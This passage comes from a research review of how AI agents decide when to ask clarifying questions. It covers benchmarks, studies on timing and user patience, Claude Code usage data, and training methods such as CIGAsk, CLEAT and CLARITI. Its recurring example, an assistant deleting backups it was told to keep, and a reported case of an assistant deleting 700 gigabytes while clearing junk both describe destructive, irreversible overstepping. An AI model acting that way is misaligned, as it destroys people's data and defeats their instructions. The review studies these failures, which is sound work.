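| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

The study's design partly explains the drop in the third column. The researchers kept only tasks that the strongest models could pass, and chose half of the shortened instructions because agents had failed every trial with them. The figures therefore don't show how often agents fail on ordinary incomplete instructions. The share of the loss that agents recovered by asking is more informative. It was only 43% to 67%, even though the user was always available and always knew the answer.

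The last column shows each model's gain divided by the total number of questions it asked over 300 attempts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked many more questions, so its gain per question was less than half of Claude's. A language model that graded the questions found needless ones in 38% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked any. Across all the models, the most common fault was packing several questions into one.

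Results varied on other kinds of task. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 scored 69% without questions and 91% with them, slightly above the 88% it scored with the full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which already scored 79% without questions, asked in only 11% of its attempts and gained nothing. On harder tasks in a simulated software company, Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 32% to 39%.

Some of the removed information was about a task's goal, which *LHAW* uses to mean what the agent should produce and what counts as finished. That is closer to a detail than to a purpose, although one of the paper's examples, "Write the summary", doesn't specify whom the summary is for. Asking helped about as much with missing goals as with other missing information. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 42% of the tasks with a missing goal when it could not ask, and 73% when it could.

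The researchers also tried replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", instead of deleting it. This could be harder for agents, which often made a confident assumption about what the phrase meant, whereas an obviously missing detail might have prompted them to ask.

### When agents know the user is busy

In another test, the researchers added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. One version said that the user was present and waiting to answer. The other said that the user was very busy, and that the agent should make reasonable assumptions about minor details and interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure. The table shows how each note affected the agent's score for partial progress, which was 39.3% without questions.

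| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy, but available for necessary questions | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

When a note described the user as very busy, the agent asked a third fewer questions than it did with no note, and lost a little over a quarter of the benefit of asking. When the user was waiting, it asked 80 extra questions but gained only 2.3 points. The agent apparently has some ability to identify the most useful questions, because it dropped the less useful ones first.

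The simulated user never got annoyed, so the test shows how an agent reacts to being told that questions burden the user, but it doesn't measure that burden. The busy-user note could also discourage the assistant from asking the question it needs to ask about the manager's order. An assistant that thinks the drive is full expects no factual failure and would probably treat the backups as a minor detail.

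### When the answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They used 84 of the *LHAW* instructions and turned off the agents' ability to ask. They supplied the missing information themselves, in a message that read as if the user had just remembered it. For each task, they worked out how many actions an agent normally takes with the full instruction and sent the message after a set share of that number.

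The clearest results came from the tasks with outside tools. "Input" here means where to find the data or file that the task needs.

| When the agent got the information | Success when the goal was missing | Success when an input was missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
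| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned the goal at the 10% mark did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but by the 70% mark, learning the goal no longer helped. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark is the first or second action. The benefit of receiving missing inputs declined more gradually, perhaps because an agent can find some of them by looking around.

The paper's figures mostly don't support the stronger claim in its abstract, that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. The result for inputs at 90% fits the claim, but on software repairs, agents that learned the goal at 90% still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. In the simulated company, agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made little difference. The samples are also small, with 18 combinations of model and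 task behind the goal column and 28 behind the input column. Asking early is clearly safer, but a late question can still be worthwhile.

When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, they asked rather late or not at all. Across 300 sessions in the simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

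For the manager's order, the share of the work completed matters less than whether the assistant has already deleted the backups.

### When the user runs out of patience

In most tests with simulated users, an agent can ask any number of questions. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated users limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and a proposal that the user rejects uses more. When too little is left for another question, the agent has to act on the information it has.

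A user's first request may also leave out a requirement or get one wrong. Users may change their minds during the conversation, sometimes because a question made them reconsider, and not say so.

The table shows how often agents built on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave users what they wanted in online shopping and in customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Method | Shopping | Shop's customer service | Airline's customer service |
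|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Just Ask, a simple asking method | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Belief Graph, another asking method | 45.6% | 62.3% | 51.1% |
| Best result of any method | 58.0% | 71.6% | 59.5% |

Asking helped much more in customer service, where the agent's actions change records, than in shopping. Zhang and colleagues think this is because mistakes about what the user wants have more serious consequences in customer service. In shopping, even the best method added only 5.5 points, and Belief Graph did worse than an agent that never asked. Only 29% of Belief Graph's shopping questions were about a requirement that was still hidden, the lowest share of any method, and it uncovered 14% of what users had left unsaid. Poor questions were also worse than none in the search experiments.

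The researchers chose how much patience each question uses up, so the results don't show how quickly real people lose patience. They do suggest that an agent that can ask only a few questions gains a lot from choosing them well. Nobody has tested why-questions in this benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for misunderstandings in 16,596 real conversations with a company's agent over ten weeks. They found a mismatch between what the user said and what the user wanted in 23.7% of conversations, counting only cases where two judges agreed. Those conversations needed more tool calls and got lower scores than similar ones without a mismatch. Some of the mismatches will have been harmless or easy to correct, so 23.7% isn't the chance of a serious misreading, but it shows that misunderstandings are common outside the laboratory.

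### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The worst misreadings lead to irreversible actions. Asking a question can prevent these only if the assistant lacks information that the person has. If a manager has said to keep the backups and the assistant deletes them anyway, a question would not have helped, because the assistant already had the answer and ignored it. A technical limit on what the assistant can delete would have prevented the loss.

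The assistant that deleted 700 gigabytes while clearing out junk is a less clear case. If it was unsure which files counted as junk, listing the files and asking for approval might have saved them. If it ran the wrong command, asking first might not have helped.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements without seeing the steps before and after each action, so it could have missed, for example, that a later command removed the backup of a deleted file. Even if the true share is several times higher, an assistant could stop before every irreversible action it wasn't sure about without stopping very often.

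### The case for acting first

One view is that an assistant should usually act first and state its assumptions, and ask first only in exceptional cases. Most actions can be undone, many wrong guesses do little harm, and people often find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to specify everything in advance. Acting first also saves the person from answering questions the assistant has already guessed correctly.

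An assistant can also avoid guessing by covering several interpretations in one reply. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small language model to do this. Someone who asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" may want the budget to apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model writes out both readings and gives a database query for each, so the user can pick one without another round of conversation.

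On one set of questions about short texts, this model scored 83.0 for how closely its answers matched the right ones, against 75.1 for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. The two methods used different underlying models, so the format may not explain the whole difference. When a question in that set was clear, only 41% of the answers the model gave were right, because it kept adding unnecessary alternatives. It added fewer with clear database queries, where 75% of its answers were right. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving too many interpretations is better than silently choosing a wrong one.

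That is a fair argument about answers, which a user can ignore without harm. For a deletion, the assistant could only show two plans, one for a full drive and one for withdrawn consent, and the manager would have to pick one, which amounts to answering a question.

People who use agents a lot seem to prefer letting them act. Anthropic reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without their approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to have switched from checking every step to watching and intervening when needed. This works well for programming because programmers can usually go back to an earlier version of their code.

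Acting first relies on somebody noticing the mistake. In *Is That Clear?*, people who were asked no questions accepted 39% of the flawed replies, even though the requirements were beside the reply and the instructions told them to check. Afterwards, they said they had noticed the specific problem in only half of the flawed replies. In the earlier example, if the manager also caught only half of the assistant's wrong guesses, knowing the reason for the deletion would be worth 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 if the manager caught them all.

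An assistant can therefore reasonably act first if the person will see what it assumed and can still undo the result. The case for asking first is strongest when it is about to delete the last copy of something, or when other people will rely on the result before anyone checks it.

### Developers' rules and what Claude Code does

The developers' written rules come close to this position. OpenAI (2025) wants its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This test is useful for the manager's order because an assistant applying it would consider the backups even though the wording is clear. Anthropic, in its constitution, likewise wants Claude to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. Neither company gives a threshold, so a model has to judge for itself how unsure it should be before asking and how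 much harm a mistake would do.

In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is at least the right direction. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of its own stops and 500,000 interruptions by people.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
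|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
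| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight of Claude Code's stops was to clarify a request. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. The person's choice can reveal part of their intent, but the options leave out any approach that Claude Code didn't think of. No category is specifically for questions about purpose, though the existing categories may include some.

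The right-hand side of the table suggests that Claude Code also missed things it should have asked about. In nearly a third of interruptions, people stepped in to supply context or correct a mistake. Not all of that context was available when the work began, and a programmer may notice a problem only after seeing the code. But these people were watching closely enough to interrupt, unlike a manager who has handed over a deletion and gone to a meeting.

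## Training assistants to ask at the right time

The developers' written rules set no threshold for asking, so an assistant has to learn one in training. The usual training probably teaches it to guess instead of asking.

### Why a guess beats a question

Developers commonly show people a request with two replies and ask them to pick the better one. They then train a second language model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In the simplest version, the people and the reward model judge each reply without seeing what happens next.

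Suppose people rate two replies to the manager's order to delete last year's interview recordings. One reply reports that the recordings are gone and the backups are safe, and the other asks what the deletion is for. A rater who assumes the drive is full will think only the first reply finished the job. With the scores from the earlier example, that reply looks worth 10 points, although its true average is 4. The rater also can't see what asking would achieve, because the manager hasn't answered yet.

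A rater may still prefer the question if it looks sensible, but that is a poor test of whether it helps. In an experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a language model graded the quality of questions, and the researchers used its grades to train a small model that asked questions for a customer-service agent. On airline tasks the agent succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% when nobody asked anything. (The test had only 50 airline tasks, so the difference is about three tasks per run.)

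Showing a model examples of good questions may not be enough to teach it to ask them. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions. Its answers improved, but in the test it never asked a question, even when the request was ambiguous.

### Scoring what happens after the question

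One remedy is to let the conversation continue and score a reply by its outcome. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) did this with simulated users who ask the same ambiguous question but mean different things by it. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), each of these users answers the model's clarifying question, and training favours the question that most helps the model recover what each user meant. If the simulated users were managers with different reasons for requesting the same deletion, asking about its purpose could satisfy all of them.

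CollabLLM, also from 2025, simulates how conversations would continue and combines scores for task success, efficiency and engagement. STaR-GATE (2024) is an early example of the same idea. A model questions a simulated user, then trains on those of its own conversations that most raise the probability of an ideal reply, which another model has written to suit that user.

Li and colleagues point out that STaR-GATE doesn't score individual questions. If a conversation contains one useful question and two pointless ones, the model learns to imitate all three.

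### Giving each question its own score

Several methods from 2026 try to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at the same request and training makes the better attempts more likely. (REVOIR also puts a value on each question, but needs no training.)

CIGAsk, the method of Li and colleagues, rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer:

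gain = log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A question gets no reward if the reply leaves the probability unchanged. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, for a reward of about 0.42.

For example, a user asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount" when the company's accounts gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", and the user just restated the request. The model then gave a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

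The gain can't teach a model that never asks, because it only scores questions the model has asked. CIGAsk therefore also rewards the decision to ask or answer. On a request that the dataset labels as ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing extra for answering straight away. The model also gets a separate reward for a final answer that matches the correct one.

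The belief-shift reward in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* is similar to CIGAsk's gain, but it uses a written statement of the user's true goal, included in the training data, in place of the correct answer. The reward is the average log-probability the model gives to each token of that statement after the question and reply, minus the average before them. Not asking earns zero, so the model scores higher by staying silent than by asking a question that lowers this average.

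A small model trained this way asked questions on behalf of five larger agents. It asked 1.2 questions per task, and the agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task, and the agents' success rate fell slightly, to 23.0%. The agents' own ability limited how much questions could help. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions and only 18% when it had the user's full intent from the start.

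Both rewards can overvalue a question, because the assistant might have reached the same result without asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by running the rest of the task from the same point with and without the question. The value of a question is the average result after asking it, minus the average result when the assistant carries on as it normally would. At each point the program usually runs five continuations: two without the extra question, two with a question it predicts will help, and one with a different question. A small additional model learns to predict the difference, and the finished assistant asks whenever the predicted gain is above zero.

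This measures the value of information for a particular assistant instead of an ideal one. During training, that value rises if the assistant gets better at using answers and falls if it gets better at working without them. In one example, a user wants a script that averages a column in a file but doesn't say which column. Before training, the model used the first column. After training, it wrote a script that let the user choose the column, so it no longer needed to ask.

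On travel-planning tasks, CLEAT raised a small model's score from 26.7% to 63.7%, while the best alternative reached 50.5%. Huang and colleagues also trained the same model with a method adapted from CollabLLM. The resulting model correctly judged whether an instruction needed a question 67.9% of the time, compared with 84.0% for CLEAT. The comparison may be unfair to CollabLLM because the adapted version learned from a fixed set of simulated conversations.

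### Asking when nothing is missing

An assistant rewarded for asking questions can learn to ask too many. The table shows how different versions of CIGAsk handled 1,952 requests about company accounts. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the wording of the final answer matches that of the correct answer.

| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
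| Untrained, told to choose between asking and answering | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Trained only to imitate examples | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for deciding to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| CIGAsk without the gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Full CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Full CIGAsk with another model, Gemma-2-9B | 81.3% | 3.1% | 0.774 |

The untrained model asked more often when the request was clear than when it was ambiguous. Full CIGAsk was far better at telling the two apart, but it still asked questions in response to about 26% of clear requests. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly 60% of the requests it asked about would have been clear. With Gemma-2-9B, the figure falls to about 17%. The same training can evidently produce an assistant that asks few unnecessary questions or one that asks many, depending on the model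 it starts from. Each result also comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

CLEAT's rate of unnecessary questions is harder to determine. On IN3, a set of instructions that are sometimes underspecified, it asked for clarification on 85.6% of the underspecified ones and judged 84.0% of all instructions correctly. Because the 84.0% is an average over both kinds, CLEAT must have judged the fully specified instructions less accurately, asking about at least 16% of them. A model trained to imitate demonstrations judged 77.5% of all instructions correctly, which suggests that imitation can teach some models when to ask, even though it failed with CIGAsk's model.

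An assistant can recognise that a request is missing information without finding out everything that is missing. On another set of incomplete requests, CLEAT resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of cases, though this was the best result of any method tested.

Most requests to an assistant are probably clear enough, so even if it rarely asks about clear requests, most of its questions can still be unnecessary. The belief-shift experiments don't report separate question rates for clear and unclear requests, although the small number of questions per task is encouraging.

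### What to ask about and what people can answer

When a model needs to ask, it also has to choose which question to ask. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which missing information does the most harm when an agent repairs software. They sorted the gaps in 112 badly underspecified reports of software problems into six categories. They then removed information from other reports and ran an agent on 700 of the shortened versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

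The researchers used Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit among factors that act together, to estimate how much each category contributed. They turned the estimates into weights and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask about the categories with the highest weights.

| Missing information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
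| What error occurs | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to carry out the repair | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside documents | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

Error messages ranked highest, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as a trend. They conclude that concrete diagnostic information helps the agent more than abstract statements of the goal. A bug report is an unusual instruction because its purpose is nearly always to get the bug fixed. The agent already knows that purpose and lacks the details, which seems to limit how much the finding counts against asking why.

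A question about something important is still useless if the person can't answer it. People who report a bug can share an error message or their Python version, but they are unlikely to know in what order the program's internal components run. The researchers compared answerable and unanswerable questions and found that the answerable ones tended to be specific and narrow in scope, to ask for something the person could observe, and to call for something the person could do. The manager could probably answer "Have any of the interviewees asked you to delete their data?" but may not be able to answer "Which systems hold derived copies?"

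CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores. They measure whether the request already contains the answer to a question, whether the question is too generic, whether the person could answer it, and how much weight its category has. A set of questions that fails an early check gets a reward of zero.

On 250 test cases, the repair agent succeeded 22.4% of the time without questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5 and 36.8% with questions from CLARITI. The last two differ by only three cases, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions on average and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When the researchers left the answerability score out of CLARITI's training, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. Even with the score included, the simulated user could answer only 37% of CLARITI's questions.

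### Choosing questions when patience is short

M R and colleagues trained an assistant for users who may answer only a few questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each one into details and hid 1 to 15 of them. A language model turned the rest into a short request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote a description of the image the user wanted. The researchers rewarded it according to the share of hidden details that the assistant's description contained.

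When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained and untrained versions recovered about the same share (13.6% and 14.8%), so nearly all of the improvement came from asking better questions and using the answers.

A second version was trained with impatient users, who could stop answering at any point. When tested with impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained only with patient users. This is surprising, because one would expect training with impatient users to teach it to ask the most important questions first.

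Neither version learned when to stop, because during training the assistant never decided how many questions to ask. When the researchers let the trained assistants decide, the assistants usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. An assistant can therefore be good at choosing questions but poor at judging whether it needs another one.

### Whether this training would teach an assistant to ask why

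None of these rewards rules out a question about purpose, but most of them would reward one only under special conditions.

| Method | What the reward depends on | When it would favour asking the manager why |
|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Whether the reply makes the correct answer likelier, and whether the request has an "ambiguous" label | Somebody has labelled the order ambiguous |
| Belief-shift reward | Whether the reply makes the written goal likelier | The written goal reflects the withdrawn consent |
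| CLEAT | Whether the task goes better after the question | The score takes account of the backups |
| CLARITI | Whether the full request contains the answer, and how much that kind of information matters | The full request states the purpose |
| Training with hidden image details | How many hidden details the assistant recovers | The purpose is one of the hidden details |

CIGAsk could even make an assistant less likely to ask why. The manager's order is clearly worded, so a person preparing the dataset would probably label it clear, and the assistant would lose 0.3 each time it asked what the deletion was for. CLARITI has a similar weakness because it counts a question as answerable only if the original report contains the answer. A purpose that nobody wrote down would therefore count as something the user can't say.

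Another obstacle is that several methods train the assistant to ask for one detail at a time. CIGAsk's simulated user must answer only the single point in the question, and M R and colleagues' simulated user is supposed to reveal at most one detail per answer. IntentRL also rewarded asking one thing at a time. The rule is useful because without it the assistant could simply say "Tell me everything you left out." But the main advantage of knowing the reason for an instruction is that it can settle several details at once. If the simulated manager may mention only the backups, the assistant can't learn that asking why would also have settled the transcripts and the clip in the training presentation.

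M R and colleagues give a good example of why purpose matters. If someone wants a picture of a family having breakfast for an advertisement in a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table matters more than the food. But their training data consists of descriptions of photographs, which don't include what anyone wants the pictures for, so the assistant could learn that people often leave out the table but not that they might want the picture for a catalogue.

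CLEAT's comparison is the best suited of these to why-questions, because it credits a question with everything that goes better afterwards. If asking why kept the assistant from leaving behind the backups, the transcripts and the clip, the reward could reflect all three. However, CLEAT can choose only from up to six pieces of missing information listed by another model. That model is instructed to name specific information that would help complete the task. It might list the reason for the deletion, but nothing ensures that it will.

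*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training an assistant to ask about purposes. Its household robot first works out a person's high-level intention, which is close to a purpose, and then the concrete task that would help. It can ask a question at either level, and an answer about the intention can guide its guess about the task. The robot also keeps a record of earlier days, which could save it from asking the same thing again.

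Their measure of success divides the robot's accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. By this measure, a robot that asks once at every step and gets everything right scores 0.5, the same as a silent robot that is right half the time. This discourages excessive questions, but it treats every mistake as equally bad, so bringing the wrong cup would count as much as deleting the last backup.

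A more direct way to teach an assistant to ask about purposes would be to train it on pairs of identical instructions given for different reasons. For example, a manager might tell the assistant to delete files because she needs space, or because the interviewees have withdrawn consent, and the assistant would be scored on which files are left. The training would also need many instructions where the reason makes no difference, so that the assistant learns not to ask about those. None of these experiments used such pairs.

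### What simulated users can't teach

All of these methods rely on simulated users who know exactly what they want. The answer is fixed before the conversation starts, and the assistant has to find it by asking questions. A real manager may not know the reason for an instruction, or may remember it only when asked.

A simulated user also has no private reason to protect and doesn't take "Why?" as a challenge. The impatient simulated users in the image study stopped at a random point, whereas M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop when they feel they have said enough.

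The quality of the simulated user affects what the assistant learns. When Li and colleagues used a weaker language model to play the user, its replies fitted the hidden meaning in 1 of the 8 cases they checked, compared with 8 of 8 for a somewhat larger model. The assistant trained with the weaker user asked questions about 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%, presumably because it had learned that the answers weren't much use. Simulated users can also be too helpful, revealing the goal even after a vague question. The belief-shift experiments therefore trained with a strict user who gave information only in reply to a specific and relevant question.

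But a simulated user can also be too strict. One instructed to reject broad questions would make the assistant less likely to ask "Is there anything else I should know?", even though a real manager might well respond by mentioning the withdrawn consent.

### Evidence from real people

Few studies check whether training with simulated users carries over to people. CollabLLM's developers tested it with real users on writing tasks. M R and colleagues mention a preliminary study from another project, UserRL, that had only five participants, and report a much larger study of their own.

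In that study, 76 people completed 456 rounds, half with the trained assistant and half with the untrained one. In each round, a person saw a target image, wrote a request for a copy of it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. People answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained assistant's final images were closer to the target. The questions and answers improved the image's score on a standard measure of similarity by 0.016 with the trained assistant and by 0.0085 with the untrained one.

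The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the other assistant's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. People read and wrote more in total but finished in about 7 minutes and 20 seconds instead of 8 minutes and 54 seconds. When people answered one question or none, the two assistants' results didn't differ significantly, which suggests the benefit came from the conversation.

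This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. It is much weaker evidence about learning when to ask, because the assistant asked a question at every turn and the participants decided when to stop. The participants also had the target image in front of them, so they could look up any answer, and they had no goal of their own beyond matching it.
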